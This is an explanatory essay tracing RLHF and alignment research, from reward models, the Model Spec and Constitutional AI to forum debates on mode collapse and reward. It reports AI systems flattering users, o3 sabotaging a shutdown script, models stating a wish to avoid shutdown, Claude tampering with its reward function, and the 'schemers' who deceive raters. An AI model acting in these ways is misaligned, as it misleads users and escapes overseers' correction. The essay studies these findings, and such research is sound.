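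On this evidence, OpenAI could reasonably postpone extrapolation, since a model can be useful without it, but by fitting one reward model to many people's judgments it was already choosing whose preferences count. DeepMind's 2018 agenda had set that choice aside as the "preference payload", but Gabriel doubted that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load the values later. For example, reinforcement learning maximizes a total, which suits some moral theories better than those in which rights limit what anyone may do for the greater good.

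### How a reward model adds up preferences

Suppose labelers compare three answers to a political question. Sixty percent of them rank the answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to either of the others:

| Comparison | Share preferring the first answer |
|---|---|
| A or B | 60% |
| A or C | 60% |
| B or C | 100% |

InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the researchers trained the reward model on every pair. If each pair counts equally and each answer gets a single score, the standard formula orders the answers by their average share of the votes. The averages are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C, so B gets the highest score, about 0.31 above A, although most labelers prefer A.

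If the researchers had left out answer C, A would have led B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Including C changes the winner, even though C loses to both A and B. Voting theorists call this method the Borda count. It has some merit here, since B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 40%. Still, whoever chooses the answers to compare can affect whose preferences win, perhaps without realizing it.

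Training then amplifies B's lead, as it does with sycophancy. Ouyang and colleagues multiplied their divergence penalty by 0.02. Without the additional language training they mixed in, the ideal policy under this penalty would multiply the odds of B over A by exp(0.31/0.02), a factor of several million. Actual training stops far short of that policy but moves toward it. Ouyang and colleagues recognized part of the problem. They wrote that the average labeler's preference may be the wrong target, and suggested that labelers from a minority group might deserve extra weight when a text particularly affects that group.

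Yudkowsky's proposal would also have weighed how strongly people feel. InstructGPT's reward model learned from labelers' rankings of responses, which don't record this. Two labelers can submit the same ranking even if one finds the lower-ranked response offensive and the other only slightly dislikes its style.

Gabriel cited the impossibility theorems of social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, which show that every rule for combining individual rankings violates some mild requirement of reasonableness. Gabriel therefore wanted a fair process for choosing principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse. The principles might come from existing agreement on human rights, democratic votes, or asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society. Yudkowsky had hoped that people's values would converge as they learned more, whereas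 Gabriel assumed that reasonable people would go on disagreeing. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), Gabriel and Ghazavi also urged researchers to look beyond the case of one person and one AI system, which most technical discussions assumed.

Forum writers haven't settled on an answer either. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a later forum post, calls extrapolated volition the "long-standing proposal" for what "human values" means and offers an alternative.

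### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI now gives its main answer in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In March 2026, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* linked the document to OpenAI's wish for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The guidance now follows five values, with faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation. The other four are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and care.

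InstructGPT blended the preferences of labelers, researchers and customers into one score. The Model Spec instead ranks the parties. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A model must understand the intentions and values of users, developers and OpenAI, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Other people affected by a model's actions can't direct it, but it must consider them under the values of care and harm minimization.

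Under the revised document, a model should extrapolate more than InstructGPT was trained to, using earlier conversations and other context to work out what people intend and prefer. It should also strengthen their ability to choose for themselves, and it remains under human oversight. This approach is closer to Yudkowsky's advice for a friend than to extrapolated volition, since the user can still correct the model's guess.

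凤凰网 also reported that OpenAI acknowledged its current models don't yet fully follow the revised document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the revision similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that several considerations already support the answers to many of the added examples, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

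## Anthropic's assistant papers and forum predictions

Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) called an AI aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for missing details. An honest one gives accurate information, and when it claims 80% confidence it is right about 80% of the time. A harmless one avoids offensive language and politely declines to help build a bomb. A few months later, OpenAI listed possible targets for alignment but deferred choosing among them.

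### Three words in place of a theory of values

Forum writers had asked for an account of human values that a very capable AI could safely optimize. Askell and colleagues instead wanted criteria that were easy to remember and covered most of what people want from an assistant. They described much of the earlier alignment research as "rather speculative and theoretical", and thought researchers had lacked general-purpose systems to study until large language models arrived. They shared the worry that extremely capable AI would pose a different kind of problem, but they wanted to align current systems first. If repeated attempts failed, researchers would learn which problems were hardest, and people would have a reason to be more cautious.

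Their appendix defines alignment more generally, as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes alike. It also defines the three adjectives in stronger terms. Helpfulness there means always trying to do what is in people's best interests. An assistant would first have to know what those interests are, so the full-strength definition includes the problem of ambitious value learning.

Askell and colleagues left open whether the ranking of outcomes should reflect preferences, idealized preferences, wellbeing or ethics, and how to combine different people's rankings. They hoped that progress wouldn't require certainty about these questions, but warned that training might implicitly favor some answers. For further discussion they cited Gabriel's philosophical article, which the InstructGPT paper also cited on the question of whose values count.

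They also considered a fourth criterion, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people intended. They compared it to corrigibility, citing the 2015 workshop paper on that subject by Armstrong, Yudkowsky and others. They thought a system that isn't handleable would also be less helpful and more harmful. The workshop paper treats correction as a separate problem because an agent with the wrong goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal.

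In the first experiments, the researchers simply showed the language model 14 invented conversations before each real one. These totaled 4,600 words and featured a polite, accurate assistant. This made models better at picking the preferable answer from each of about 200 pairs that the researchers had written, and larger models benefited more. The models improved even on harmlessness, although the invented assistant never refused a harmful request. They scored best on honesty, which the researchers found ironic because the same models made up information in conversation.

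Contractors then compared models of different sizes. Their ratings rose steadily from 200 million parameters to 13 billion but barely changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues doubted that the two largest models were equally capable, and attributed the similar ratings to the contractors' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly. If they were right, ordinary conversation was already becoming too hard for hurried labelers to judge well.

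### Labels for helpfulness and harm

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) added RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and mostly let labelers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Labelers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. They chose the better reply when working on helpfulness, but when working on harmlessness they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Labelers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the 77% that OpenAI's summarization team had reached.

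The goals of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. When someone asks how to rob a bank, for example, the more helpful reply is usually the more harmful one. A preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. Preference models trained on both kinds of data learned to handle both, and larger ones did so more reliably.

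Some early assistants recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to their own procedure. A flat refusal was enough to score well on harmful requests, and because labelers had always picked the worse reply, the data contained little guidance on what an excellent reply would be. The researchers wanted the assistant to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and trying to talk the person out of it. This failure differs from the systematic error Christiano described, because the labelers had done what the researchers asked, so a better model of their mistakes wouldn't have helped.

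The training worked well by the labelers' standards. They preferred the assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers thought many of the writers' questions were too easy.

Honesty was harder to teach through comparisons. Bai and colleagues had told labelers that "lying isn't helpful", yet labelers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. In one test, the assistant either admitted that it didn't know how US presidential elections work or gave a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The preference model scored the fluent answer much higher. The researchers concluded that labelers stop penalizing errors once the errors are subtle enough, and that developers may need other methods to teach honesty. This is the argument about tasks people cannot judge, but they cite no source for it in this passage.

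### Measuring the alignment tax

Both papers also measured how much alignment training reduces models' abilities, which forum writers called the alignment tax. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. The EA Forum's entry lists a 2017 essay by Yudkowsky, "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time". In *Current work in AI alignment*, the published version of the talk, Christiano (2020) discussed two ways to reduce the tax: developing algorithms that are easier to align, and finding ways to align existing ones without losing much of their usefulness.

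LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the tax as the extra developer time, extra computing power or loss of performance involved in ensuring that a system is aligned. Askell and colleagues measured the loss of performance and gave no source for the term "alignment tax".

| Intervention | Smaller models | Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sample conversations, tested on Python programming | Clearly worse | Better |
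| Sample conversations, tested on predicting a passage's last word | Slightly worse | Slightly worse |
| RLHF, tested on seven benchmarks without worked examples | Worse | Better |
| RLHF, tested on the same benchmarks with worked examples | Worse | About the same |

Bai and colleagues called the improvement in large models an "alignment bonus". Programming ability also improved modestly, although labelers had hardly discussed code. A few sample conversations improved a programming model slightly more than RLHF did. The comparison between large and small models may have favored the large ones, because nearly all the labeled replies came from models with 52 billion parameters. OpenAI had mixed ordinary language training into RLHF to keep its models from losing ability, which Anthropic's researchers didn't need to do.

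The results support the view that developers have little reason to release a large model without this kind of training. In its 2018 agenda, DeepMind wanted aligned agents to be competitive so that developers would have little reason to use unaligned ones. But Anthropic compared its assistants with raw language models, which are awkward to use, and even companies with no interest in safety would pay for training that makes a model follow instructions. Christiano was concerned with a different choice, between an AI that robustly tries to do what people want and a more competent AI that doesn't. The benchmarks also leave out the labor of collecting more than 160,000 comparisons, which is part of the alignment tax in its original sense.

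### Principles in place of labels

Anthropic's next method removed much of that labor. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human judgments of harm with a model's judgments, guided by 16 written principles:

1. An assistant trained only to be helpful answers a request meant to provoke harm, such as how to break into a neighbor's wifi.
2. The researchers have it criticize its answer in light of a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite the answer. They repeat this up to four times.
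3. They train a new model to imitate the rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a separate language model judges which better satisfies a randomly chosen principle.
5. A preference model learns from these judgments and from human judgments of helpfulness, and ordinary reinforcement learning follows.

The preference model was trained on 182,831 AI judgments of harm and 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness. The resulting assistants were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than ones trained entirely on human labels, and they almost never gave evasive answers. The AI's criticisms in the second step were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful than the originals.

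Part of the advantage came from a change in the instructions to labelers. For the final tests, the researchers told labelers to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were equally harmless. The older assistants were trained on human labels collected without that instruction, and those labels had probably rewarded evasion.

Written principles reveal assumptions that labels leave implicit. Bai and colleagues remarked that developers can't avoid choosing some principles, even if only implicitly. The constitution is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, since it comes from outside the comparisons. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. This resembles the forum's appeal to idealized judgment, but a language model determines what such a person would say, based on its training text. The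 researchers chose the 16 principles ad hoc and wanted a wider group of people to redevelop them.

The AI judge could also be overconfident. When prompted to reason step by step, it assigned probabilities near 0 or 1, and the assistants trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers got better results by restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. This limit prevents highly confident labels but, like the allowance for random answers in the 2017 preferences paper, it can't reverse a judgment that favors the wrong answer.

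With too much training, the assistants became harsh or included stock phrases in most answers to hostile requests, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The paper describes this as Goodharting, citing Gao and colleagues, so replacing human labelers had not removed the gap between a proxy and its target.

### Predictions about flattery and survival

The fourth paper, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022), tested whether existing models showed behaviors that forum writers had predicted, rather than training a new kind of assistant.

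One prediction came from *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra compared training an AI to a child hiring an adult to run a huge company the child has inherited. Some candidates sincerely want to help (saints), some want only the child's approval (sycophants), and some have plans of their own (schemers). All three types can do equally well in the interview, so the child may struggle to tell them apart. A developer who rewards good-looking behavior may have the same trouble with AI models.

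Cotra's 2022 post *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* applied the worry to a method much like RLHF. In its scenario, developers train one powerful network on many difficult tasks, including developing software and writing novels, with human feedback as part of the reward. Such a network might learn to do whatever earns a high rating, including deceiving the people who rate it.

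The other, older prediction was that very different goals lead to some of the same subgoals. Steve Omohundro argued this in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and Bostrom did so later. An AI that has to book flights and one that has to prove theorems both do better if they keep running, have more resources and prevent changes to their goals, so either could resist being switched off without fearing death.

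To test many such behaviors cheaply, Perez and colleagues had language models write the questions and filter out bad ones, producing 154 sets. Hired reviewers agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels marking which answer would show the behavior.

In the sycophancy tests, a made-up user gives a short biography and then asks a question about politics, philosophy or AI research. The biography reveals the user's likely opinion, so the researchers could count how often the model's answer matched it. Sixteen other test sets covered risks from advanced AI, such as whether the model would accept being shut down, take an opportunity to gain power or wealth, or cooperate with copies of itself. Some tested whether it would accept a new goal that made it more, or less, helpful, honest and harmless, which helps distinguish a model that is willing to be corrected from one that merely agrees with the correction.

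Larger models were more sycophantic. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's view more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and AI research. Larger models also more often gave answers expressing a desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals.

Models without any RLHF were already sycophantic, and RLHF did little to reduce this. But with more RLHF, models' answers more often expressed a wish to avoid shutdown, and they contained stronger political views on gun rights and immigration. These were among the first known cases in which more RLHF made a model's behavior worse.

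### Stated desires and actions

A model that chooses the answer "I would not want to be shut down" may have no tendency to prevent a shutdown. Its training text includes many stories about machines that want to survive, so it may be continuing a familiar story. RLHF can also make a weak leaning look firm, because it concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers.

This objection is stronger against the prediction about resisting shutdown than the one about agreeing with users. A test that records whether a model agrees with a user measures that behavior directly, while a multiple-choice answer about shutdown is only indirect evidence of whether the model would act to resist it.

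"Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models" provided more direct evidence in 2025. Researchers at Palisade Research had AI agents solve a series of math problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When it was also instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that, in the same setup, the resistance disappeared once they made clear in the instructions that shutdown took priority over the math problems. They attributed the behavior to conflicting instructions more than to a drive to survive.

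The original prediction is that an agent will protect itself in order to finish its task, which doesn't require such a drive. The first result fits that prediction. The second shows that the tendency was weak enough for a clear instruction to override it. Someone persuaded by the strongest forum arguments would not expect the same of a far more capable system.

### Sycophancy after 2022

The 2023 LessWrong post "OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size" disputed how general the finding of sycophancy before RLHF was. Its writer, nostalgebraist, ran the same kind of test on OpenAI's models. The base models, which had no further training, showed little or no sycophancy, while some models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions showed a good deal. Sycophancy before RLHF may therefore depend on the training text or the format of the test.

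There is stronger evidence that human feedback contributes to sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. Training against a preference model made some replies less truthful, though it didn't make every form of sycophancy worse.

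In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. By OpenAI's account, the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In "Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy", the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy.

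This is close to what Cotra had described, since training on approval produced a system that sought approval and did well in its evaluations. Unlike in the worst version of her prediction, users noticed within days. Flattery subtle enough to go unnoticed would be a harder problem, and we can learn little from the withdrawal about how common it is.

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) objects that research on sycophancy has left out the human in the loop. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured effects on people in a large study in *Science*, "Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence" (2026). The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right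 and less willing to make amends. They also trusted that model more and preferred it. A company that trains on such preferences will therefore reward behavior that misleads its users.

Short tests may also underestimate sycophancy. "Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs", a paper at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Giving a model a stored profile of the user increased agreement the most, by 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect varied between models and kinds of context. Like the measurements of reward models by Shapira and colleagues, these results suggest that sycophancy remains common but depends heavily on the model and the situation.

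### Which forum texts the papers cited

The three papers on building assistants cite no forum texts, though all three thank Christiano for discussions or comments. Page limits don't explain the missing citations, since all three papers first appeared as preprints. *Constitutional AI* credits the idea of AI-assisted supervision to the 2018 papers on amplification and debate, so that argument did reach it through earlier papers. Perez and colleagues, by contrast, cite Cotra's 2021 essay for the idea of sycophancy. One coauthor, Evan Hubinger, was a frequent Alignment Forum writer who worked at MIRI at the time.

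Citations of forum texts became more common. In this comparison, two of the nine papers from 2017 to 2021, DeepMind's agenda and the debate paper, cite a forum text. Three of the five papers from 2022 do, and all three are from OpenAI. Including Anthropic's 2022 papers by Bowman and colleagues and by Perez and colleagues would raise the 2022 count to five of seven.

The forum texts cited in 2022 mostly concern how to supervise AI systems, how to find out what they know, and whether they might deceive people or seek power. Neither the OpenAI papers nor the paper by Bowman and colleagues cites a post from the value learning series. Cotra's essay is relevant to learning from human judgments, but it is about what goals a model develops when people reward it, while the series is mostly about what an observer can infer about what people want. Cotra's question was easier to turn into an experiment,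 because researchers can ask models of different sizes the same question and count the answers.

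## How forum writers responded to RLHF papers

Ideas also traveled from the papers to the forums, most steadily through the Alignment Newsletter, which Shah started in 2018. It summarized recent papers and blog posts and gave Shah's opinions separately, so someone who came for an OpenAI paper might find a LessWrong post discussed a few lines below. It also kept the older arguments in circulation. Issues from November 2018, May 2019 and December 2020 link to *What is ambitious value learning?*, as does a May 2022 forum post titled "RLHF".

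Early comment threads, such as the one on DeepMind's 2018 agenda, were largely about how different research plans fit together. By 2022 people could try OpenAI's trained models, and forum writers began to argue about what the training had done to the models.

### Blaming RLHF for mode collapse

A researcher who publishes as janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse* on 8 November 2022. Its original title ended with "due to RLHF". Mode collapse is the narrowing of a model's output to a few favored patterns. Janus compared davinci, the original GPT-3, with text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Many people assumed that text-davinci-002 was the InstructGPT model described in OpenAI's paper.

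When janus asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there is no one answer, often giving its next word a probability above 99%. If janus changed a sentence partway through, the model adjusted to the change and then returned to almost the same ending. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, slightly favoring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. But text-davinci-002 gave a much flatter distribution when janus had it imitate a Python interpreter.

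Some readers suggested raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. A temperature of T raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. Janus found that 1.4 made little difference and that 1.9 soon produced word salad. Suppose a model gives the most likely next word a probability of 99%, one sensible alternative 1%, and each of 50,000 nonsensical words one in a billion. At 1.4, the most likely word still has a probability of about 95%, but at 1.9 the nonsensical words together have about 46%.

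| Temperature | Favorite word | Sensible alternative | All nonsensical words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 0.005% |
| 1.4 | 95% | 4% | 2% |
| 1.9 | 50% | 4% | 46% |

The sensible alternative barely gains, because the nonsensical words are so numerous that they take most of the probability the favorite loses.

RLHF was a plausible cause, because it can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability. If a reward model scored 97 only 0.1 higher than every other number, and the divergence penalty had InstructGPT's weight of 0.02, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of 97 by about 148, raising a probability of 1% to about 60%. Christiano added in the comments that a reward model scores each answer by itself, so it can't represent a preference for variety across answers. He also thought some narrowing was desirable, because a model that is 80% sure of something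 should answer "Probably" every time rather than "Yes" in four conversations out of five.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* also describes two models that OpenAI had over-optimized against learned rewards. One, from the appendix of the 2020 summarization paper, wrote its summaries in a fixed template with recurring misspellings. The other is known only from an anecdote of Christiano's. OpenAI had accidentally over-optimized it for positive sentiment, and every story it continued ended up at a wedding party. In at least one case, it dropped the story and started an unrelated one about a wedding.

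### The correction

Janus published the correction on 19 November 2022, eleven days after the original post. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains that several credible sources had told janus that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF for text-davinci-002. Janus had then found a note in OpenAI's InstructGPT announcement that described the training method for the models the company offered customers as "similar but slightly different".

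A commenter supplied the details from OpenAI's index of its models. The company had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers written by people, along with model-written answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. It used RLHF for the next version, text-davinci-003. Leike had told another commenter that the top-rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had undergone RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have copied its narrowness from them, so the correction didn't fully rule out RLHF as a cause.

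Janus had discussed the model's behavior "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and had perhaps mistaken their silence for confirmation. The person who chose the post for LessWrong's curated list wrote that they probably wouldn't have done so had they known. OpenAI's share of the blame came up again in February 2025 in *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training by imitation). One participant accused the company of lying for most of 2022. Another replied that OpenAI had never explicitly claimed the two models were the same, but agreed that it was easy to think so and that the company had done little to clear up the confusion.

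In March 2023 others at Conjecture tested the claim on a model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that text-davinci-003 did not fixate on the number 97, and that across several prompts the base model's choices were not consistently more varied than its own. Janus had also asked text-davinci-002 to continue a story about a lawyer representing a Google chatbot, and in its continuations the narrator repeatedly walked out early. In the new test, the original davinci usually ended the story the same way. The post suggests that the divergence penalty keeps an RLHF model's variety close to the original model's, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

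The penalty limits the loss of variety, but the example of the number 97 shows that the loss can still be large when the penalty's weight is small. The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that the test measured variety one word at a time, so a model could vary its wording and still end every story at a wedding. Gwern also found that text-davinci-003 wrote poetry in a single cheerful style and was much harder to steer away from it than its predecessor. The post's writer replied that they had not been trying to show that janus's observations were wrong. An update to the post also acknowledged that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed that RLHF had made the model's probabilities less accurate.

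The evidence therefore supports janus's description of text-davinci-002 but not the original explanation. The episode also shows a weakness in forum research on commercial models. Janus could run any number of prompts, but only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model, and OpenAI's published paper described a different method.

### Turner's argument about reward

The second exchange was about a premise many forum arguments shared. In 2022 Alex Turner, whose doctoral research was on reinforcement learning theory, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training an AI with a reward doesn't normally produce an AI that wants the reward. Turner had believed otherwise even after finishing that research.

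The argument starts from what the training algorithm does. In the simplest form of the method that RLHF uses, each update to the network is

change in weights = step size × reward × (direction that makes the chosen action more likely)

A reward of 2 changes the network's weights twice as much as a reward of 1. The reward is a number in the training code, and the network does not have to represent it. Turner therefore proposed calling reward a "cognition-updater".

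Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. The robot's network is processing information about trash and cans as it works, so the training updates strengthen the computations that led it to put the trash away. Turner saw no reason for the robot to seize the button if it later learned that the button existed, because training had never strengthened any thoughts about buttons. A robot that cared about clearing trash would even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

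Turner answered the usual counterargument, that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training equally favors wanting reward, wanting to reach the goal and wanting to reach red things. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but most people don't treat that as their only aim.

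This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, applied to the AI instead of the person. An AI's good behavior in training fits many goals, just as a labeler's choices fit many reward functions, so identifying the goal the AI has learned requires further assumptions.

Turner concluded that alignment researchers should "stop worrying about finding 'outer objectives' which are safe to maximize". If he is right, several earlier arguments lose a premise. Ambitious value learning and Yudkowsky's version of Goodhart's law both depend on an AI maximizing a learned function, which an RLHF policy need not do. Shah had already questioned whether AI should be described as a utility maximizer, and Turner added a reason to doubt that any function an AI did maximize would be the one in the training code.

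This criticism doesn't undermine the 2022 over-optimization results of Gao and colleagues. Those results hold whether or not a high score was the policy's goal, because training can strengthen any behavior that exploits the reward model's errors. Best-of-n sampling does search directly for the output with the highest proxy score.

### Replies to Turner

Christiano agreed that trained policies probably don't purely optimize anything, but thought Turner had overstated the case. No one rewards a task perfectly. Wherever the reward and the task differ, a policy that chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will outscore one that tries to do the task, and training favors the higher score. The simulated hand of 2017 is an example of such a difference, but its behavior isn't enough to determine whether a system has learned to seek approval or just to put its hand in a certain place.

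Turner answered that this explains why training might favor reward-seeking but not how a network would develop it. He described an agent trained to want raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, that learns of a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it understands that eating the blueberry would change what it wants, it may never enter the maze, and training can't reinforce an action the agent never takes. Another commenter objected that existing systems that plan by predicting future rewards would go straight for the blueberry.

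The objection led Turner to add a note in September 2023 limiting the essay to algorithms that learn a policy directly, without planning through a model of the world. The narrower claim still covers the standard algorithm for RLHF. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question from October 2024, records that Gwern still thought reward was the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

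Turner withdrew part of the argument in December 2025. The 2022 essay had assumed that an agent learns about reward only after it has other goals. A language model learns about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considered reward-seeking more likely than before but still didn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. He pointed to an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gradually led Claude toward tampering with its own reward function, but it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That is good evidence about one model's willingness to tamper, though a model could also seek reward without changing the code that computes it.

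### Christiano's defense of RLHF

By early 2023 some forum writers thought RLHF research had done more harm than good. Christiano (2023) answered them in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* on 25 January, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since 2015 he had believed that the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people, perhaps with AI help, to evaluate its actions and train it on their evaluations. He also expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and an AI might behave well until it was too late to correct. But before 2017 most researchers he spoke to had little interest in these deeper problems, because they thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical for more ordinary reasons. RLHF was meant to show that such training was practical and so motivate work on the deeper problems.

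This account helps explain why the 2017 preferences paper left out Christiano's own argument about systematic error, since demonstrating the first step didn't require solving the problems of the later ones. The account is a recollection from more than five years afterward, but it is consistent with the work on amplification and debate he published in 2018.

Christiano wrote that much of the earlier alignment research dealt with parts of the problem that RLHF already solves and didn't address the important ways in which RLHF fails. He wrote that some of it would matter only if learning from people required far more feedback than they could give. One commenter asked which work he meant. Christiano's criticism applies poorly to the best arguments in Shah's series, which assume unlimited data and so don't depend on how much feedback people can give.

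Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, made the sharpest objection in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF had made ChatGPT a commercial success, and estimated that ChatGPT had affected AI development about as much as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano thought that a free and convenient chat interface mattered more than RLHF, and that people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He expected training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well.

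Part of the disagreement about money turned out to be a misunderstanding. Habryka was counting total AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so the $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano was probably happy to accept that figure. He guessed that an increase of that size might bring advanced AI forward by a week or two, and that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. They still disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed.

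Christiano used the corrected history of text-davinci-002 to argue that RLHF mattered little. OpenAI had trained that model by imitation and its successor with RLHF, yet the difference between them was modest. Commenters noted that OpenAI might also have changed the training data, which made the comparison uncertain. Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence that RLHF mattered more. The chatbot had behaved so erratically in February 2023 that Habryka considered it commercially unviable, and Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Gwern's guess was weak evidence because Microsoft's training process was secret, and the mode collapse episode had shown how unreliable such guesses were.

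Another commenter argued to Christiano that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the alignment researchers who developed it first had achieved nothing, and that if not, they were responsible for speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or differently, matters even when others would eventually have done it, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. The reply is sound, but judging the work this way depends on estimates that neither side could check.

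A commenter citing janus's post also objected that RLHF makes models less safe than ones that only predict text, because it moves them away from the ordinary human writing they learned from. Christiano answered that nearly all the differences janus described come from supervised fine-tuning, and that predicting what human demonstrators write is hardly more dangerous than predicting what people write on the internet. He asked for an explanation or demonstration of the supposed danger.

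### Old arguments after the experiments

Some forum writers used the experiments to revise their arguments, while others used them as new illustrations. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a list on the EA Forum, does some of both. It predicts that one serious kind of failure will probably disappear with better engineering and more capable systems, and cites recent work at Anthropic as a sign that other problems will become more prominent. It also retells the wedding party anecdote to support the claim that reinforcement learning makes a model more goal-directed. The anecdote shows that the model's behavior was narrow, but a fixed habit could produce the same behavior as a goal.

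Academic researchers published a longer list of problems in a 2023 survey. The forum post *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* presents the survey and introduces RLHF by quoting Christiano's description of it, from a forum essay, as a "basic solution" that would make harder problems easier to work on.

Armstrong made the clearest revision of any contributor to the value learning series. His early 2023 forum post, "Large language models can provide 'normative assumptions' for learning human preferences", addressed the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows are necessary. A language model is trained on many descriptions of people regretting mistakes and explaining what they wanted, so it can supply many of these assumptions without anyone writing them down. The theorem still holds, because someone has to decide to trust the model's interpretation of human behavior.

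### Whether GPT-4's grasp of values counts against the old arguments

GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and respect moral limits fairly well. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett asked whether Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, all associated with MIRI, should therefore conclude that aligning AI with human values was easier than they had thought.

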